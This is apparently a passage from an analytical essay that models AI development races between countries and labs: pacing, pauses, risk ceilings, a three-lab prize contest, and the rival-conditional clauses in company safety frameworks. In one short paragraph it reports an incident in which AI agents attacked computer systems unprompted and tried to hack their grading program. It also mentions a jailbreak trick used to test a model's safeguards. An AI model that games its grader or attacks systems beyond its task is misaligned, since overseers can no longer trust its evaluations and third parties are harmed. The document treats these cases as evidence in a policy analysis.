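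The lag could also grow without any cheating. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported fears within both companies that some of their models could not safely be released. Holding back such a model protects the public from it but leaves rivals with a less accurate picture of the frontier. In the race model, that makes mutual pacing harder to sustain unless the company shows its progress another way.

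In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed that no model should help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. A company could still hide the model it was training, but it couldn't use that model to build a second hidden generation. The rule wouldn't reveal a model that was too dangerous to release, but it would stop the company from using it to build a successor.

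Outside evaluators could shorten the lag without a release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding them in the companies, which Amodei considers essential for verifying any promise to pace. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, favours periodic assessments of a whole company over the usual checks on a single model at release. Rivals learn nothing from a check at release until the lag is already over. If the companies published the results promptly, an assessment every six months would keep the lag to about six months.

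Publishing an evaluator's findings is the difficult part. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. To check whether an agreement is holding, a rival needs to know how capable the hidden models are, but not how the company built them. A published capability level might therefore be enough, if rivals trusted the evaluator and the figure revealed little about methods.

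This version of the model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its release. In February 2026, METR began a pilot exercise on the concern that systems can be dangerous before then. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If internal systems are dangerous, a firm that cheats runs the extra risk before it earns anything from the new system, so cheating is less attractive than it appears in the table. But the danger also begins before its rival can respond.

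### More firms and an uncertain limit

A third firm makes pacing harder because one racer is enough to push the frontier past the limit. If the payoffs from the slowdown example stayed the same but two rivals had to reciprocate, each deciding independently, the leader would need about 41% confidence in each, up from 17% with one rival. For races without pacing, the scenarios in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* put the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures come from a different model, in which labs divide computing power between research and other uses, so they show only that extra rivals can raise the risk a great deal.

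Nobody can measure the safety limit directly, and two companies may disagree about it in good faith. Suppose one firm's estimate is slightly higher than the other's. The optimistic firm advances to its own estimate and believes that it is pacing. The cautious firm has stopped lower down and is now behind. Under the pacing rule, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, so the cautious firm draws level and then pauses. The optimistic firm moves on as its estimate rises, and the cautious firm follows again. The frontier therefore tracks the more optimistic estimate. If that estimate is too high, both firms end up above the real limit, although each is following the pacing rule.

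## When a leading country's caution raises the total risk

Both firms in the pacing model are equally dangerous at any given capability, so the risk does not depend on which one leads. Countries may differ in how dangerous they are at the same capability. If the leading country slows down to reduce its own risk, a less careful rival may take the lead, and the total risk may be higher than if the leader had not slowed down.

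### The condition for harm

Suppose the leader has a probability p of building the decisive system first, and that its system causes a disaster with probability q. If the rival wins instead, the probability of disaster is s. The total risk is

pq + (1 − p)s.

With p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and s = 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.10, or 26%.

Now let the leader keep a larger safety buffer, which lowers its own risk to q′ but also lowers its chance of winning to p′. Subtracting the old total from the new one shows that the buffer raises the total risk when

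(p − p′)(s − q) > p′(q − q′).

The left side is the drop in the leader's chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between the rival's risk and the leader's original risk. The right side is the reduction in the leader's own risk, multiplied by its new chance of winning. If the buffer halves the leader's risk, q, to 0.1 but lowers its chance of winning, p, to 0.5, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.05, so the total risk rises by four points to 30%. If p falls only to 0.7, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.07, so the total risk falls to 22%.

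| Leader's chance of winning with the buffer | Total risk if the rival's risk is 50% | The buffer backfires if the rival's risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | never |
| 70% | 22% | 90% |
| 60% | 26% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 37% |
| 40% | 34% | 30% |

This buffer cannot raise the total risk as long as the leader's chance of winning stays above about 71%, even if the rival is certain to cause a disaster. It also cannot raise the total if the rival is no more dangerous than the leader, however much of its lead the leader loses. But a leader that cut its own risk to zero would still raise the total if its chance of winning fell below 48%.

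A government may also mind losing to a rival whose AI works as intended. If it considers that outcome a fifth as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.2 in the 2013 model), s in the formula rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The government would then consider the buffer a mistake if the leader's chance fell below 64%, rather than 60%. This is a reason to care about the lead that is unrelated to the likelihood of a disaster.

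### A follower that learns from the leader

How much of its lead a cautious country would lose depends on how its rival makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries month by month, from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second. It crosses the second half of the capability scale, where three quarters of its danger falls, in the last three months.

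The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger into two parts. "State hazard" is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger system, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan assumes that the follower gains this knowledge at half the leader's rate, so the follower's greater carelessness is an input to the model.

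The follower advances through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion, which means learning from or copying what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month, so the follower's total speed is

a + δG.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and diffusion slows with it. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, and draws level after

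ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ

months, where G₀ is the gap when the leader stopped. This formula treats the follower's own research speed as constant.

Gan takes the main numbers from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. In the constant-speed formula, these figures imply that diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month and initially closes it almost four times as fast as the follower's own research does. The follower closes 69% of the original gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

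In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share; it is calculated from the two estimates and is sensitive to them. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. A follower that was six months behind but kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months instead of 12, so the leader could pause for only half as long.

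A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for good if its research is at least as fast as the follower's own, because diffusion disappears as the two draw level. If it is slower, the follower will overtake it unless the leader finishes first. At the same date and capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Since quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed, the leader can match the follower with about 0.86% of its total computing power, compared with the 50% it normally uses for capability research. If the leader uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

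### Slowing down early and slowing down late

Gan then compares several rules for the leader while the follower always races at full speed. Some rules fix how the leader divides its computing power. Under a risk ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep its monthly hazard at a set level and moves the spare computing power into safety research. Under an R&D-model lag, the leader may use only models from a fixed number of months earlier to help with research. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule, split by the country whose system causes it.

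| Leader's rule | From the leader | From the follower | Total risk | Shortest catch-up time along the way | Total if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 9.9 months | 99% |
| 12-month pause, computing power moved to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 0 | 94% |
| 12-month pause, computing power moved to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 0 | 96% |
| 5% on capability research, 25% on safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 4.5 months | 86% |
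| 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 4% | 64% | 67% | 0 | 67% |
| Full speed, with 25% on safety taken from customers | 41% | 16% | 57% | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 1.5 months | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 51% | 36% | 87% | 3.9 months | 97% |

The last two rules both lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, from 75% to 65% with the ceiling and to 68% with the lag. But with a rival also racing, the total risk rises from 80% to 97% with the ceiling and to 87% with the lag. A 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research cuts the total risk to 29%.

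The difference comes mainly from timing. The leader pauses at the bottom of the scale, where the state hazard is only about 0.2% a month by Gan's formulas. Throughout the pause, the follower stays below the level at which the model assigns it any hazard. Meanwhile, the leader's safety research runs at more than twice its normal rate, and that year's work alone cuts the hazard of every later system to about 11%. When capability research resumes, the leader has four times as much computing power as before and can cover the whole scale in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays its finish by only about five months. Similarly, according to the companion paper, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

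A ceiling has little effect while the hazard is low, so it slows the leader mostly near the top. Merely having a system at that level, with only the safety knowledge gained in a full-speed race, carries a hazard of about 60% a month, roughly 250 times the hazard at the bottom. While the leader holds back, the follower nearly catches up in capability, but it has less safety knowledge and no ceiling of its own. A lag also delays the leader most near the end, when models improve fastest and an old one is much less useful for research.

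In both cases the leader stays ahead to the finish, so caution can backfire even if the rival doesn't win. The rival only has to spend longer at a dangerous level of capability before the leader finishes, a possibility the simple formula with p and s leaves out. Caution can also lower the total risk even when the follower catches up. This happens in the pause that moves computing power to customers, where the total risk falls from 80% to 71%.

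The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late. It argues that haste is most dangerous then, and that extra time is also most valuable because smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's calibration leaves out the second effect, since a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at every capability level. If late research were several times as productive, slowing late would look better than it does in the table. The AI Futures Project also accepts that more time at low capability may be preferable if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models.

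The result does not show that every risk ceiling is a bad idea. The one in the table is loose, leaving the leader with a 65% risk of its own, while the AI Futures Project's worked example aims for about 40%. In the companion paper, if safety research is productive enough, a lab that does it first can keep to a monthly ceiling, reach every milestone no more than a year late and reduce its own risk to 8%. That paper treats the rival only as a deadline, so the 8% excludes any danger from the rival's systems.

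The best time to pause also depends on how fast AI develops. If the leader needs 36 months at full speed instead of 18, Gan finds that its best option is to pause after almost 15 months. The total risk is then 49%, compared with 87% in a race.

### If the follower's danger continues

The figures for total risk assume that all danger ends as soon as one country reaches the top of the scale, for example because it uses its AI to protect everyone from the other's. The last column of the table shows the risk if the danger instead continues until the follower reaches the top too. The 12-month pause then leaves a risk of 94%, only slightly below the 99% of a full-speed race.

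The ceiling and the lag no longer raise the risk, because a race is already almost certain to end in catastrophe. The best rule in that column slows the leader the most. At 0.85% on capability research, the leader takes about 47 months and gives the follower little to copy, so the follower is also slow and has more time to learn about safety. Both finish at about the same time, so the risk is 67% with or without the assumption.

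A simple calculation shows why finishing first matters less in this case. If both countries will build dangerous systems in any event, and each can independently cause a disaster, the total risk is

1 − (1 − q)(1 − s).

If the leader's risk is q = 0.2 and the follower's is s = 0.5, the total risk is 60%. Halving q lowers the total to 55%, whichever country comes first. In this case, the leader's caution can backfire only if it makes the follower more dangerous.

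The follower's knowledge of safety matters much more when the leader pauses. If the follower learned as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after the 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it kept its slower rate of learning but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. In a full-speed race, either change lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, since neither country has much time to learn. A leader that paused and then published its safety research could therefore do far more good than one that paused and kept it secret, as long as the publications didn't also help the follower advance.

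### How long the leader has to respond

A leader that can speed up again can slow down without committing itself to losing. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it argues that the United States could slow down alone for a while and accelerate if Chinese dominance became imminent. In the condition for harm, a reversible buffer reduces p by less than a permanent one. But the leader has to notice the danger and restart before its catch-up time runs out.

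The time a follower needs to catch up can shrink even if the gap in capability does not. Suppose both countries agree to pause and the follower later starts advancing in secret. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at once, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the breach would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

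Growing computing power helps the leader as well. In Gan's model, if the leader waited three years while the follower advanced, the follower would pass it, but the leader would still reach the top first, less than four months after restarting. By then the leader would have 64 times as much computing power as at the start, and the follower would have nobody ahead to copy. Temporarily losing the lead is therefore a disaster for the leader only if the follower can use it to do something decisive before the leader regains it.

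The leader can also give itself more time by making its work harder to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader used the extra time for a longer pause, the total risk would fall from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as limits on chip sales might do, would add 1.3 months and lower the risk to 24%. These figures assume that the leader's arrival ends the danger, and they leave out the cost of the measures.

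Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would make caution less likely to backfire, but only if the United States used some of it to proceed more carefully.

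### Whether the lead is worth the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the idea that racing serves a country's own interests. They doubt the usual argument for racing, which is that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all the others. A small lead may not be enough, since a country with slightly weaker AI could still defend itself. Spies may also steal the leader's models, and a rival that feared domination might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

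In the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) presses Amodei on the same point, asking which capabilities the lead is in, how large it must be and how long it must last. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

Racing, on the other hand, may be more dangerous than its supporters admit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways AI could cause a catastrophe besides escaping human control. A government could misuse an AI that obeys it perfectly, or start a war to stop a rival from getting one. Fast-moving military AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping one side locate the other's missiles and submarines. Solving the technical problem of control would not remove these dangers, and some could arise long after the first AGI. If so, it is too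 hopeful to assume that the danger ends once someone wins the race, and the last column of the table is the better guide.

Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Safety tests are also of little use to a country that won't stop when they reveal a danger.

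Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the backfire argument most directly by arguing that a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race. The formula instead keeps s fixed whatever the leader does. In the harmful case from the beginning, the leader's chance of winning falls to 50% and the total risk rises from 26% to 30%. The increase would disappear if the rival responded by taking more care, so that its own risk fell from 50% to 42%. It would also disappear if the rival had about a 27% chance of becoming as careful as the leader used to be, with a risk of 20%. In the 2013 model, too, a leader that commits to full safety can lower the risk even though it loses the race.

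Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, but it is the one Gan simulates. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and which conclusion applies depends largely on how China would respond.

Some of the evidence is out of date. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that an AGI race was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and many developers published their models for anyone to use. By May 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. On the other hand, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw signs of an opportunity for cooperation before talks between the US and Chinese governments in September 2026. It urged them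 to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the pace of development. Willingness to talk is weak evidence that either side would slow down, but it counts against the assumption that China will race regardless of what the United States does.

### What would show that a rival is less careful

The argument also holds only if s is greater than q. Anthropic offers several pieces of evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A US government centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An assessment published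 in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests related to such weapons far less often than leading American models did. Chinese labs have also often released capable models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls on them, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, the gap between 94% and 8% in the test results is too large to dismiss. But the tests concern misuse by customers, whereas most of the danger in Gan's model comes from developers who lose control of their own systems. A company that is careless about misuse could still be careful about keeping control. A lab may also have run tests that it did not publish. Anthropic's evidence of surveillance and repression in China is a reason to fear a Chinese victory, but it does not show that a Chinese system would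 be more likely to escape control.

The leader's own record matters just as much. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents make it harder to assume that q is small, though they don't show that American companies are more careless, since those companies have the most capable systems and may also disclose more.

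A fair comparison would cover the same precautions in both countries, for systems of similar capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names several that affect the risk: how developers test their safeguards, how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The last is probably the most revealing, because delaying a profitable system after a bad test result is stronger evidence of caution than promising to do so. For Gan's model, the most useful measurement would be how quickly each country's safety knowledge grows, because the results depend heavily on the assumption that the follower learns half as fast.

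Even good evidence about a rival's present conduct may not predict how the rival would behave in the lead. It may be careless only because it is behind, like the weak teams in the 2013 model. A country that fell behind through its own caution might become more reckless too. Anthropic itself expects a close race to make companies in both countries less careful. Each side may sincerely believe that it is the safer one, as in Tan's account of the "saviour premium", so a judgement made only by the leader's own experts deserves some suspicion.

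How strong the evidence has to be depends on how much of the lead the buffer uses up. In the opening example, a buffer that lowers the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 70% backfires only if the rival's risk is above 90%, and no test of refusals could establish that. If the same buffer lowered the chance to 50%, it would backfire at a rival's risk of 37%, only 17 points above the leader's original risk.

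## One company of three slows alone

A leading country's caution can backfire if the rival that takes over is more dangerous. Three equally careful companies don't have that problem, but each may still expect to lose the market if it slows down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan works out how much it helps if one company slows down and its two rivals don't.

Three AI companies cover the same stretch of development as Gan's two countries. Each company chooses once what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. If all three choose 50%, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

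A lab's safety buffer here is the size of the cut to its research share. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22, because computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows only with the square root of computing power.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each lab tries to maximise

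exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where H is the cumulative hazard from all the labs, T is the month in which the lab finishes, r is the monthly discount rate and p is its chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), so κ measures how much the market rewards being early. Gan sets r at 0.25%, Π at three times B and κ at 0.075. A lab that finishes a year before two level rivals then has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

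### The price of one more month

A lab that takes a month longer receives everything a month later, which lowers the value of its stake by r, or 0.25%. Its chance of winning also falls by κp(1 − p), or about 1.7 percentage points when the three labs are level. Each lab's stake is then worth 2B and the prize is worth 3B, so the lower chance of winning reduces the stake's value by another 2.5%. With N level labs, this second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For the three labs, the extra month therefore reduces the stake's value by 2.75% in total.

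In return, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if every lab took a month longer. One lab's delay achieves only V/N, because each lab contributes an equal part of the hazard. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the cost, which means

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, this hurdle is 8.3% a month. It is much lower under a common rule that slows all the labs together. The full reduction V then counts, and the delay doesn't reduce the industry's chance of winning the prize, since one of the labs wins it anyway. The labs as a group should therefore accept another month of delay whenever V ≥ r, which is 0.25%.

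At the racing pace, another month lets safety research remove about 10.8% of the hazard, but longer exposure to existing systems adds about 2.6%. The net gain just meets the racing hurdle. A month's delay by all three labs would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Each extra month of delay helps less as the labs slow down. Under a common rule, they would keep slowing until only 0.06% of their computing power went to capability research, and they would finish after 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. After 69 months of growth, that 0.06% would be more than a lab's entire computing power at the start, so research would not quite halt. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the best common share for capability research would be 7.7%, and the risk of catastrophe would be 47%.

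### What the hurdle consists of

Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of the 8.3%. Another 0.5 points come from each lab ignoring the two thirds of the benefit that go to its rivals, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. The next table shows what happens without one or both of these effects of rivalry.

| What drives the labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
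|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Separate choices, no reward for being early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Reward for being early, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Full race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but it would close only 39% if the labs already counted all the hazard they added. The order of these two changes matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives triple the weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

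Gan assumed the 50% research share and, rather than measuring the strength of the contest, set κ to the value that makes 50% each lab's best response to the others. The 7.5 points are therefore the remainder that discounting and the ignored hazard don't explain. If real labs race for other reasons, such as a belief that the danger is small, this method will attribute their speed to the prize.

Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% and the research share from 11% to 95%, the most the model allows. Each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool. Gan's result depends on spreading the same total hazard over more labs. If each new lab instead adds as much hazard as the others, a fourth lab lowers the hurdle slightly, to 8.0%, though the total risk still rises.

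The high hurdle is also why a voluntary promise to keep to 0.06% would not last. By the payoff formula, a lab that broke the promise and raised its share to 5% would increase its chance of the prize from 33% to 88% and its expected value by about 70%. Each of the other labs would lose about half of its expected value, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6% to 19%.

### What one lab achieves

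Suppose one lab commits to a lower share and the other two make their best responses to it and to each other. The last two columns of the table show how each lab's expected value, calculated from Gan's results with the payoff formula, compares with its value in the full race.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the lower share | Part of that reduction achieved | Restrained lab's value | Each rival's value |
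|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | −21% | more than doubles |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | −4% | about +60% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | −2% | about +40% |

When one lab of three slows alone, it reduces the risk by a little less than a third as much as a common rule would. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own restraint. In the first row, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, and their response lowers it only to 57%. The response adds little because a cut from 50% to 35% delays the rivals by only about two months.

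The result depends on adding up all the labs' hazards, which makes the danger more like a total threshold than a frontier threshold. If only the most advanced labs' systems were dangerous and rivals responded the same way, the risk would fall only to about 71%.

Going down to 10% lowers the risk by seven points but the lab's own expected value by only about 2%, because a better chance of survival makes up for most of the lost chance at the prize. Going down to 0.06% lowers the lab's value by a fifth, since it all but gives up the prize. The formula leaves out revenue from customers who would use the freed computing power, so the lab's loss could be smaller. But the rivals gain far more than the restrained lab in every row, so each lab would rather that another one slowed down.

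### When rivals speed up instead

When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. This affects the rival's reasons for hurrying in two opposite ways. A month's head start now changes its chance of winning by more, because the chance is closer to one half. But it also has a more valuable stake to lose in a catastrophe. If the restraint is slight, the larger stake matters more, and the rivals slow down, when

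Π/B > N(N − 2).

When one of three labs slows slightly, the other two speed up if the prize is worth less than three times each lab's other business and slow down if it is worth more. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that business, so they don't respond. With four labs, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times each lab's other business for the others to slow down.

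A lab that slows to 0.06% almost drops out of the contest, which raises each rival's chance of winning from one third to nearly one half. For a change this large, the formula lowers the dividing line for three labs to a prize worth about as much as B, and the baseline prize is well above that. The rivals' hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.6%, and they slow to 35%.

With a smaller prize, the rivals' response would undo part of the benefit. In the baseline, the rivals could not undo all of it if the lab went down to 0.06%, because even with both of them at the maximum of 95%, the risk would be about 68%, still below 75%. Unlike the leader in Gan's two-country model, a cautious lab here gives the lead to rivals no more dangerous than itself.

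### Safety effort that turns into speed

In Gan's model, requiring more safety research reduces the risk without making any lab slow down, but the labs respond by speeding up. The next table shows the effect of raising the safety share at all three labs. The fourth column shows what the risk would have been if the labs had not sped up, calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Safety share at every lab | Research share in the race | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research stayed at 50% | Chance under the common rule |
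|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% (the maximum) | 54% | 46% | 4.1% |

When labs know more about safety, another month of delay removes less hazard. V therefore falls while the racing hurdle stays at 8.3%, so each lab prefers to go faster. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the possible gain. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of giving it more computing power, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34%. Safety audits that don't limit speed, as in the White House accord of September 2026, therefore improve safety less than their direct effect suggests.

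Labs also speed up if safety research becomes less productive, because they then gain little by waiting. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, they put 95% into capability research, and the risk reaches 89%. If safety research produced nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

### What publication changes

Suppose every lab published its capability findings immediately, so all of them worked from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so research would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's systems, changing the common finishing date and the total hazard in the same proportion. A lab could therefore no longer get the full benefit of speed while counting a third of the danger. The hurdle would fall to r, and the labs would choose the common rule's pace without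 anyone imposing it.

This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A six-month delay would give the publishing lab a head start that multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6, and keeping research private would bring back the race. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, a point Gan leaves out.

The AI Futures Project uses the same incentive in a more limited proposal. Companies would have to spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish the code and results, with some exceptions. A company that used this computing power for capability research would pay for the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so inspectors would not have to decide which research counted as safety work.

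The proposal would also reserve 70% of computing power for outside customers, which leaves 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research. If all three labs had the resulting effective share of 10%, the risk in Gan's calibration would be 52%, before counting the benefit of the extra safety research.

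### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". The productivity of safety research also comes from that example, though indirectly. The example assumes that a government cap on each company's risk would reduce the danger to 40%, and Gan applies that figure to a 12-month pause. None of these numbers was measured, and the results describe a hypothetical scenario, not a forecast.

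The assumed research share can at least be compared with company accounts. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that in 2025 research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's spending on computing power and about half of OpenAI's, down from three quarters in 2024. Anthropic's own accounts imply that at least 73% of its computing spending went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes free users, internal use and safety work. The assumed share has fairly little effect on the total risk, which rises from 75% to 79% if Gan refits the contest so that labs race at a research share of 75% instead of 50%.

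The assumed danger matters more. Gan also tries a 25% risk at full speed, matching the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The racing hurdle then falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. A common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. If only one lab kept to that rule and its rivals didn't respond, the risk would be about 19%, so that lab would achieve roughly 30% of the reduction alone.

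Gan refits the contest in this case too, and it becomes much weaker. A year's head start now multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 before. The fitted prize effect shrinks because labs have less to fear and so need less of a prize to make them race at 50%, not because the market has changed. Removing the contest now closes between 20% and 69% of the gap, depending on the order.

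No strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience alone would then push the labs past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates, but someone who accepted the survey figures for the race itself could not use this calibration.

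It also fails if the labs need less than about 13 months to cover the whole stretch at full speed. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so spending another month at each level is riskier and delay is worth less. This is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at its baseline value, the contest still rewards speed, and labs that could finish in 9 or 12 months at half their computing power put 95% into research and finish even sooner than assumed.

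Each lab also chooses its research share only once. A lab that slows down cannot speed up again if its rivals don't follow, and the rivals cannot wait to see whether it keeps its word. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can do both, and a leader's slowdown can start mutual pacing. One lab's restraint could then achieve much more than 27% of the common rule's reduction, if its rivals reciprocated.

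## What AI companies have promised to do if rivals do not slow

Unlike the labs in Gan's model, real AI companies can make their precautions depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all written such conditions into their published safety rules, which are voluntary. The rules define levels of capability at which a model becomes dangerous and the precautions the company intends to take at each level.

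OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* allow weaker precautions when a rival is careless. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to take stronger precautions if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Other public models are as capable and less well protected | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals can make a strong case for safety |
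| What changes | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's | Google may accept weaker protection against misuse or theft | Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are good enough |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and an outside trust in some cases |
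| What the company must disclose | That it has lowered its safeguards, with evidence that they still exceed the rival's | Nothing specific about rivals | How rivals' models compare and how this affected its decision, if it relies on the comparison |

### OpenAI: following a rival part of the way down

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" one creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. For a model with a Critical capability, it promises to have them during development too, and to halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

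The clause on rivals applies to both levels. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, so a forecast is not enough. It may then lower its own safeguards, but only in the same area of capability and only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

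OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

These conditions are much stricter than the summary in OpenAI's announcement, where the company said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew immediate criticism.

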